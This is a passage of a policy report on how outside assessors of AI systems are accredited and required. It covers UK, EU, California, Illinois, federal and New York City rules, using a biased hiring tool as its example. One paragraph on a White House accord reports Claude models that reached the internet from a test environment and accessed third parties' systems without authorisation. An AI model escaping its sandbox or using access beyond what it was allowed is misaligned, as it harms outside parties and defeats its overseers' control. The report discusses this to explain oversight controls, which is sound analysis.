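All these accreditations are for certifying management systems, so none would show that a firm can run the name test on the hiring tool. The UK government described existing efforts to accredit AI assurance as limited in scope.

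### Firms, people, registers and designations

Accreditation is one of four main ways to decide who may be trusted to assess AI:

| Method | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accrediting organisations | Somebody watches the firm work and comes back later | It needs standards to check against, and AI has few |
| Certifying individuals | The qualification stays with the person who has the skill | A qualified person may still work for a firm that wants a mild report |
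| State registration or licensing | It can bind everybody who sells audits, and the state can remove offenders | A register may check very little, while a strict licence may shut out small firms |
| Designation by a public authority | Officials answer for each choice and can fit it to a particular law | Officials may lack expertise or face political pressure |

The UK government's 2025 roadmap compared accrediting firms, certifying people, and giving a quality mark to particular processes, such as bias audits. It concluded that building a profession had the most potential in the near term. AI assurance firms do such varied work that requirements for all of them would be hard to write.

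The roadmap raised concerns about process certification, partly because of the time it takes. Certification under the Common Criteria, a cybersecurity scheme, takes an average of six months to a year. Process certification could also give the false impression that experts agree on a method, and make it harder for firms to update their methods later.

An AI assurance profession needs courses and qualifications, but the government's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves because useful courses are scarce and relevant training is expensive. The boundaries between AI assurance and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work are also unclear. The government therefore thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately.

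It announced a consortium in June 2026 to do the groundwork. BCS, the professional institute for computing, leads the consortium and lists a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics among the outputs due in the first year. BCS considers a professional register a likely way for people to show they follow the code. Another group will work out what information assessors need from their clients.

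The founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. Organisations like these have most of the relevant expertise, but some have a stake in the result. BSI sells certification, UKAS accredits BSI, and BCS could gain members from a new profession. No trade union or group of job applicants is among the founding members.

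Accredited certification of individuals has begun on a small scale. In August 2026, UKAS accredited the training and certification company PECB to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems. PECB (2026) says it was the first to get this accreditation. The roadmap's finding that no UKAS-accredited organisation offered certificates in AI assurance is therefore out of date. But the PECB certificate concerns ISO/IEC 42001, and a person could earn it without ever testing a hiring tool for bias.

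### What people in the field think of a profession

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, is based on interviews with 15 people who work in or know about AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how to turn these into requirements and how much of each to demand.

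They generally supported accreditation and certification for assurance professionals and teams, but disagreed on who should provide it. That disagreement raises the question of who checks the certifiers, because a certificate in AI auditing is worth little to an employer who doesn't accept the body that issued it. Some also thought certification might not make practice consistent enough to improve it. Opinions on technical standards were mixed, since standards give assessors a clear scope but can limit what they look at.

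Groves and colleagues propose certifying assessors in separate tracks. An auditor of hiring tools might take a common course on risk and then study discrimination law and the statistics of comparing groups, while an assessor of medical software would study other subjects. This seems better than one general certificate, though each track needs examiners who know the subject.

Fifteen interviews can't show how common these opinions are, but the interviewees' doubts deserve some weight because many people in the field would benefit professionally from a recognised qualification.

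The study also defines "third party" more strictly than ISO/IEC does. It counts an assessor that has a contract with the company it assesses as a second party, and one without such a contract as a third party. By that definition, an accredited certifier that the integrator hires is a second party. Accreditation bodies check for conflicts of interest, but they accept the usual arrangement in which the client pays.

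An exam shows only what an assessor knew when they took it. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that bodies overseeing assessors reassess their competence regularly, keep public registers, hear complaints and whistleblower reports, and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. It also recommends requiring professional insurance once insurers offer suitable cover.

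Disciplining individual assessors could counter personal incentives that accreditation of firms tends to miss, such as the stake Arthur Andersen's partners had in keeping Enron as a client. If a professional body can strike individuals off its register, a lenient partner risks their own career as well as the firm's reputation. The threat works only if someone discovers the leniency and clients care whether an assessor is registered.

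### California's two laws and Virginia's study

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent verification organisations.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines such an audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the ban as covering AI audits in general, which is broader than the law. If the integrator commissioned a fairness test only to reassure customers, the assessor would probably not have to register.

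To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a short description of its services and its standard procedure. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence before issuing a registration number, and the public register must state that listing is not an endorsement by the state.

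The obligations after registration are more demanding. Auditors may not assess their own work or take on an audit in which they have a conflicting interest, and each team must collectively have the skills the audit needs. Reports must describe their limitations, including gaps in evidence or access. Auditors must keep their records for ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct. Anyone can report a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate the auditor and remove it from the register after giving it a chance to respond. The register thus relies mainly on catching bad auditors after they have started work.

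The legislature weakened one protection before enacting the law. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company could apply as soon as the audit ends.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's independence rules. If one of them breaks the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates, so California relies on an existing regulator to check this group.

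Registration also costs money. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 200 auditors registered and fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $25,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it might deter a small non-profit from registering.

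SB 813 does not require any developer or deployer to hire an IVO, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It requires the same agency to publish criteria for IVOs, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation, by 1 January 2028. An applicant must show its qualifications and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must consider the applicant's expertise, staff and independence. An IVO may charge a company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

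The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* describes a 2025 version of the bill that told an applicant to audit itself to ensure its independence from industry. The chain of checks would have ended there, with little assurance that the applicant was independent. By June 2026 the bill would have created a state commission to set safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency will look at existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

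*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents the law as the first framework of its kind in the nation. The law takes effect in January 2027, but nobody can rely on a California IVO until the agency has written the criteria and designated one.

Virginia considered going further with HB 797, which as introduced would have let a state technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that became law instead requires a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, and what the framework would cost, according to Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). If the commission recommends a framework, it must also consider licensing. Its report was due by 1 November 2026, and the Transparency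 Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

The Virginia study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. An unfair rejection for a warehouse job is neither, so a licence based on those standards might be no evidence that an assessor can test the hiring tool for bias.

### How the EU designates notified bodies

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that wants to be designated as a notified body applies to the public authority that its member state has chosen for this task. The application states which types of AI system the firm can assess and includes an accreditation certificate or, if the firm has none, other evidence of its competence. A member state may leave the assessment of applicants to its national accreditation body.

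The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, the firm can begin work as a notified body. The Act bars the firm from helping to design or sell the systems it assesses and from consulting on them. The national authority monitors the firm and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

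Because a notified body can work for clients across the EU, one careless national authority could create a problem for every member state, much as DigiNotar did for every browser. Other member states can object to a notification, which reduces the risk if their officials read the notifications closely. The Commission lists notified bodies and the laws they cover in a database called NANDO, so a buyer can check whether a firm's designation covers AI or another area, such as toys.

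### Whether checking procedure is enough

Critics can point out that accreditation mostly checks how assessors work, while there is no agreed test of whether an AI system is safe. An accredited firm might have qualified staff, no conflicts of interest and perfect records, and still use a method that misses the danger. The UK government's roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. AB 1405 allows for the lack of agreed methods, since it requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only to the extent that appropriate ones are available.

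Defenders can reply that procedure still keeps out people who don't know the work or have a reason to hide its results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good assessor using current methods finds 60% of a tool's serious faults and a poor one finds 20%. If 40% of assessors are poor, the average is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%.

If accreditation reduces the share of poor assessors to 10%, the average rises to

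0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%.

That is a worthwhile gain, but raising the average above 60% would require better methods as well as accreditation. Accreditation could also do harm if employers took it to mean that assessors find nearly everything, and so stopped checking their own shortlists.

An assessor's conclusions are harder to check for some AI systems than for others. For the most advanced models, even experts disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe, so an accreditation body has little to compare the conclusions with. Assessments of hiring tools are easier to check, because a second team can rerun a test that changes only the applicant's name and compare the results.

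The Standards Council of Canada concluded from its pilot that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general, and that for riskier uses certifiers should combine it with sector-specific schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as forestry and food safety already do. A scheme for hiring tools could require a minimum number of real applications for the job in question, a name test at the employer's own cut-off, and a comparison of applicants with and without career breaks. An accreditation body could then give several assessors the same tool with a known fault and see which ones find it.

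## Where laws and agreements call for outside assessment

Even a well-accredited assessor of hiring tools has no work until somebody orders an assessment. The integrator might order one because a law requires one, because it has publicly promised one, or because its customers or insurer want a report. If it ignores a law, a regulator can fine it. If it breaks a promise, it may lose some goodwill. If only its customers or insurer wanted a report, it loses the customers who insisted on one. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that demand for independent assessment comes from regulation, liability or market expectations, and that it is still lower than the value of the work justifies.

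| Regime | Who or what is assessed | Against what | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | The tool | The Act's high-risk requirements | The integrator itself |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and products | The system | The same requirements, plus any product law | A notified body |
| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale risks, such as help with weapons | External evaluators, alongside the developer |
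| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of advanced models | The state law | An independent auditor |
| White House accord | Companies with advanced models | Their own safety controls | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Draft federal law | Large developers of advanced models | The draft's rules, and whether safeguards are adequate | A licensed IVO |
| New York City | An employer's hiring tool | No pass mark; the audit compares groups by sex and race | An independent auditor |

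Most of the newer measures concern catastrophic risks and the developer at the top of the chain. Of these regimes, only New York City's requires an outsider to assess the hiring tool itself.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The AI Act lets the integrator carry out its tool's conformity assessment alone, so no outsider has to examine the tool before it starts scoring applicants. The integrator checks its quality management system against the Act, uses its technical documentation to check whether the tool meets the requirements, and confirms that its design work and monitoring match the documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Regulators can later ask for the documents, fine the integrator, and order it to fix or withdraw the tool.

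The same rule covers almost every purpose on the Act's high-risk list, including education and credit scoring. The exception is biometrics, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. A provider can assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied technical standards or specifications that the EU recognises for this purpose. Otherwise it needs a notified body. AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the checks the law already requires for that product. For riskier products, these usually involve a notified body.

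A notified body reviews the provider's quality system and documentation, has access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests. It can also demand access to the trained model if other checks prove insufficient. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system until it fixes the problem.

According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers required few outside checks because existing certifiers knew about product safety, while the listed purposes carry different risks. The Act therefore limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase", and the European Commission can later extend notified-body checks to recruitment without a new Act. This caution was reasonable when few firms could do the work, but it means the applicant's confidence in the tool depends on the integrator's own claims. A regulator can review the integrator's file but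 may never do so.

The July 2026 amendments also postponed the requirements for systems on the high-risk list, including hiring tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce what it calls systemic risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can show that they do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta chose not to in 2025. Developers that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show compliance some other way.

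A developer that signs agrees to have qualified external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. The code allows two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process.
- The developer looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

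To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The developer has to give them adequate access, information and time, which can include access to a version of the model with few safeguards. The code leaves considerable room for disagreement about what is adequate. A developer could consider two weeks with the customer interface enough, while the evaluator might want two months and access to the model's internal calculations.

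The second exception closely resembles a proposal that Soder and Oueslati (2025) made in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* while the code was still in draft. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The rule prevents a developer from using a shortage of assessors as an excuse without having searched. It also gives new assessment firms some reason to expect customers.

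Opponents in industry argued that compulsory assessment would hold back innovation. Soder and Oueslati replied that the cost is small for companies that spend millions or billions on training, and that without it the burden falls on the smaller firms that build products on the models. The first claim holds at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, since a basic audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue about 0.1% of that revenue. The second is more doubtful for the hiring tool. The code requires every signatory to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. None of these covers hiring bias, so an integrator that wanted to know whether the model marks people down for career breaks would still have to test for this itself.

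Soder and Oueslati also wanted the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators. The code has no such scheme, so the developer picks its evaluators and judges whether they qualify. The AI Office has at least considered the question, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about it.

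The developer includes the results in its report to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The developer still decides whether to release the model, but since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and fine those that break the Act's rules.

### Annual audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California and New York already required large AI developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

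The duty applies to "large frontier developers". California's law, which Illinois drew on heavily, defines these as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The maker of a hiring tool would fall far below these thresholds.

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, each large developer has to write, publish and update every year a framework that covers:

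- how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
- cybersecurity and internal governance;
- evaluations by third parties;
- risks from using its models inside the company.

It must also publish a report before it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to the Transparency Coalition, the law also sets requirements for access, record-keeping and publishing audit results. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so no one can yet judge the audits by their results.

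Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. A developer can no longer rely only on its own account of what it did, but the auditor examines compliance, and much of what the developer must comply with is a framework it wrote itself. Suppose one developer promises to spend six weeks testing every model for help with biological weapons, and another promises two days. The first breaks its promise if it stops after five weeks, while the second can easily keep its promise and still know much less about its model. A company that expects strict auditors therefore has some reason to promise less. The list of required topics limits this, since the company can't leave out biological risks altogether if they could be catastrophic.

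Lawyers disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to work as a national standard in practice. The second description seems more accurate for audits. A developer has no reason to run separate safety programmes for Illinois and Ohio, so an Illinois audit will probably examine the programme that protects users everywhere.

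### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The controls should also keep models from accessing other people's systems in unintended ways.
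2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems found.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The concern about models breaking into other systems came from recent events. Anthropic, for instance, had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed third parties' systems without authorisation. For that problem, the first layer could be software that blocks and reports unexpected connections. An internal team would check each week that the software is switched on. An outside assessor might try to make such a connection from inside the test environment to see whether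 an alarm goes off. If it didn't, the board committee would want to know why.

The layers are sensible, and large companies use similar ones for financial controls. But the accord is voluntary and creates no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. The signatories left open the possibility of later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

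The external assessor's findings go to the board committee. None of the four layers provides for sharing them with the integrator, the employer or the public, so the accord could make a model safer without giving anyone further down the chain a new reason to trust it.

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with different assessments. One might hire a team for three months and let it choose what to test, while the other might ask the consultancy that designed its controls to spend three days confirming that those controls exist.

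Defenders of the accord can reply that detailed rules would be premature while methods are changing, and that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Both points have some merit, but the meetings would let the companies being assessed write the rules for their assessors. The signatories could instead have cited existing rules, such as the AEF-1 conditions for independent evaluation. Schellman would benefit from a requirement to use accredited firms, which is a reason for caution about Desai's preferred remedy, but readers can see the gap for themselves in the four layers.

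Some of the same companies have made separate promises about access. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight, and *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful.

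### The draft federal law

A proposal in Congress would replace some of this goodwill with legal duties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for comment before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

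The draft would require every large frontier developer to retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and have it conduct an audit and assessment every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and submit a plan with their benchmarks and methods. The Center's director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it stopped being independent, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

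Developers would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They could impose narrow security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any important restriction in its report. The lead auditor would sign a statement that the report was accurate and that the firm was qualified and had no conflict of interest. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for example because a model had gained a new ability, it would have seven days to notify the director.

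Unlike an auditor who checks only compliance, the IVO would also judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, so a developer could not pass merely by keeping a weak promise. The draft sets a demanding test of adequacy. Safeguards must reduce risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and likelihood of both.

Imagine that a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. On a simple expected-value reading, the risk is acceptable if the chance of disaster is below

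20 billion ÷ 1 trillion = 2%.

An IVO could examine the company for months and still be unable to tell whether the chance was 0.5% or 5%. It would also have to estimate the benefits, which is not normally an auditor's job. Under the definition, a private firm would decide how much danger the public should accept, although the director would have to approve its methods.

The developer would still choose and pay its IVO. The draft could weaken the IVO's incentive to be lenient by letting the director order an extra audit to reproduce or validate earlier findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. A lenient IVO would also risk losing its licence.

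Most of the fines concern procedure. A developer that failed to hire an IVO, refused it access, kept poor records or misreported the results would face up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Refusing access for a month could cost about $30 million. A developer could also be fined for not following its own published framework, but the draft sets no fine for having one that an IVO considers inadequate. The developer would have to report what it had done about the IVO's recommendations, and the director could write rules on when corrections are required.

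The full reports would go to the director and to any state attorney general who opts in, and they would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Center would publish only periodic summaries of the combined findings. The integrator would learn that the developer had been audited but could not read the IVO's assessment of the model inside its tool.

The audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Each developer would have its first audit a year after enactment and another every six months after that, or about four before the rules expired. For the same three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That would probably displace at least part of the Illinois law, so developers might face deeper but temporary audits instead of permanent yearly audits of compliance. State and city laws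 on how people use AI, including New York City's rules on hiring, would still apply.

None of this is law. In July, members of both parties introduced a separate bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, which takes audits and transparency reports from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

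### What New York City learned from hiring audits

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of hiring tools. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten working days before using it. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in its vendor or the employer.

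The audit compares people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the same impact ratio that Fairly AI used in Singapore's pilot, counting any score above the overall median as a favourable result. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer with a poor result to keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

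Using the median can hide differences in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the logistics company. Scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the women's average is a tenth of a standard deviation lower. About 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the overall median, so the impact ratio is about 0.92. But the company interviews only the top fifty, who would be about 28 men and 22 women. The ratio is then 22 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.79, below the 0.80 that many people use as a warning sign.

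The city's rules also define the covered tools narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The logistics company would be covered, because it interviews whoever has the fifty highest scores. If it told recruiters to give the score and a reading of the CV equal weight, it could argue that the law no longer applied. An outsider would find it hard to check whether recruiters did so in a busy week.

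In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use covered tools. If 5% of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 20 should have published an audit, and nearly all of them did. If 40% used them, about 156 should have published one, and only one in nine did. The students could not tell how many employers used covered tools, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools and don't have to disclose a decision that it doesn't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

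Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fairly even-handed, but an employer with a bad result could also have stopped using its tool, decided that the law did not cover it, or not published the audit.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who had worked under the law. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Interviewees also said the definition of a covered tool had narrowed until most companies considered themselves exempt. The interviews can't establish how many of those companies were right, but they do explain how so few audits could appear without companies openly defying the law.

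In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had also received only two complaints about such tools in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved, let alone that the employer should have published an audit of it. The auditors also found that the city's telephone helpline misdirected most of their test calls on the subject.

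The evidence is fairly strong that the law produced few public audits, and weaker that many employers avoided it. None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer, which would require comparing employers' decisions with and without the law. The law did lead to some of the first public bias audits of commercial AI, and it gave auditors practice. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

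### What the assessor sees, and what follows a bad result

An outside assessment can protect the applicant only if the assessor sees enough to find the fault and somebody then acts on the finding. The regimes that require or ask for outsiders differ widely in both respects:

| Regime | Access | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | Documents and data; the model if necessary | The provider and authorities | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
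| EU code of practice | "Adequate" access, information and time | The AI Office; perhaps a public summary | The developer weighs it before release; the AI Office can step in |
| Illinois SB 315 | Set by the law's access rules | The law requires publication | Evidence that the developer broke state law |
| White House accord | Not defined | The board committee | The committee should ensure a repair |
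| Draft federal law | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The Center's director; some state officials | Fines for some breaches, and possible orders to make corrections |
| New York City | Data on past or test candidates | The public, in summary | No penalty under this law for the result itself |

Only the notified body can directly keep a product off the market, and the EU doesn't require one for hiring tools. New York publishes the information most useful to applicants but attaches no consequence to it.

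The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment scheme could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The hiring tool illustrates each problem. An auditor who follows New York's formula will not check whether the tool penalizes career breaks. The American rules for advanced models concern mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, so they don't require anyone to consider unfair rejections. And a vendor could cite a narrow audit in response to a complaint about a problem the auditor never examined.

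Lawmakers can reply that a narrow audit is at least feasible. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Any competent auditor with the same data will get the same value for New York's ratio. But the city could keep that advantage and still require more, since auditors can do the same calculation at the employer's real cut-off and for applicants with and without career breaks.

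### Pressure from buyers and insurers

Where no law requires an assessment, the logistics company can still refuse to buy a tool without one, because several companies sell recruitment software and it can choose another vendor. The integrator has less leverage over the developer. Soder and Oueslati contrast carmakers, which usually have enough leverage to demand extensive certification from their suppliers, with European start-ups that have to accept a large AI company's terms or go without. Market pressure is therefore more likely to produce assessments of the finished product than of the model inside it, while most of the new laws do the reverse.

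Buyers also have to know what to ask for. If the employer accepts any report labelled "independent", the integrator will buy the cheapest. Partnership on AI expects demand to grow as assessors improve and more people understand AI risks. This is slow because assessors need customers in order to improve, and customers are waiting for better assessors. Public bodies and large employers could speed it up by writing the same minimum scope into their purchasing contracts, such as a test on real applications for the job in question. One thorough assessment could then satisfy many customers.

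An insurer could offer a lower premium to vendors with a good assessment, but the discount probably wouldn't pay for the assessment by itself. In an invented example, the integrator pays $40,000 a year for insurance, the insurer offers 10% off, and a decent assessment costs $30,000. The integrator saves $4,000 and needs another $26,000 of benefit to break even, such as a contract it would otherwise have lost. Because a discount has to be smaller than the premium, it can only cover an assessment that costs less than the insurance.

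Partnership on AI similarly concludes that insurance is not a ready-made way to get more companies assessed. To price the risk, insurers need much of what assessors still lack, such as agreed measures and records of past failures. It also expects insurance to cover mainly legal liability. Unless rejected applicants could win compensation for the penalty for career breaks, an insurer has little financial reason to ask for the test.

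## What a passed assessment does to liability

If rejected applicants sue over the hiring tool's penalty for career breaks, the integrator will show the court its favourable November report. The law could treat that report in three ways. It could treat the report as evidence that the integrator took care, which the court would weigh with everything else. It could make the report the basis for a presumption, so that the court would assume the integrator acted properly until the applicants showed otherwise. Or it could make the report a bar to the claim, which would end the case however good the applicants' evidence was.

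### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 went through all three, starting with the most protective. The March 2025 version gave defendants a complete defence if a private body designated by the state had certified the AI at the time of the injury. The defence covered personal injury and property damage, but not intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, objected that this would protect careless deployers as well as developers. In its example, a company keeps using certified self-driving software after noticing serious safety problems, and a car kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

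The bill's author then agreed to a rebuttable presumption of due care for developers only, which contrary evidence could overcome. In May 2025 a committee held the bill back, according to Plural Policy, which tracks legislation. The law signed in September 2026 contains neither the shield nor the presumption. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, an audit under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability.

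Other laws already have each of these effects. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have made anti-bias testing relevant evidence in discrimination cases about automated hiring tools. The quality, scope and age of the tests are also relevant, as is what the company did about the results. The November report would help the integrator little on career breaks, because the assessor never tested for them.

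Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet a requirement if it follows an EU-recognised standard covering that requirement. This presumption would help the integrator with regulators, but it doesn't settle a claim for compensation.

The closest model for a bar on legal claims is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks most state-law claims about their safety. The regulator spent an average of about 1,200 hours reviewing each application. In 1996 the court had refused the same protection to devices that went through a review averaging 20 hours, which mainly checked whether they resembled older devices. SB 813 would have based its protection on a certificate from a private body.

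### Whether protection is a good bargain

The case for liability protection starts from the risk a company takes by documenting its own faults. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* points out that such a company shows plaintiffs where its weaknesses are, while a competitor that says little avoids that risk.

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, shows one way around the problem. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May 2026 a judge let Workday keep its bias-testing data from the applicants suing it. Attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the testing in a fact sheet. The article advises other companies to set up their bias testing the same way. A vendor can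 therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and still keep the results from the people it may have harmed. If it hires an outside assessor and publishes the report, it gives up that secrecy, and it may want something in return.

Pillsbury, a law firm, presented SB 813's original "certification shield" as such a reward, one that would reduce legal uncertainty and encourage responsible development. The argument needs four premises:

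1. Fear of lawsuits keeps some companies from submitting to outside checks.
2. Protection would change their minds.
3. The checks would prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits does.
4. The protection would end when the system changed or somebody found a new fault.

The third is the hardest to establish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool causes losses of $500,000 a year and lawsuits compensate 10% of them, so victims bear $450,000. If a bar on claims leads to assessments that prevent 60% of the losses, victims bear the remaining $200,000 and are better off as a group. If a lenient assessor prevents only 5%, they bear $475,000 and are worse off. On this simple model, victims gain only if assessment prevents a larger share of the harm than lawsuits now compensate. The model leaves out the care companies take because they fear being sued, so the real threshold is higher. Even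 if victims gain as a group, anyone harmed despite the certificate gets no compensation.
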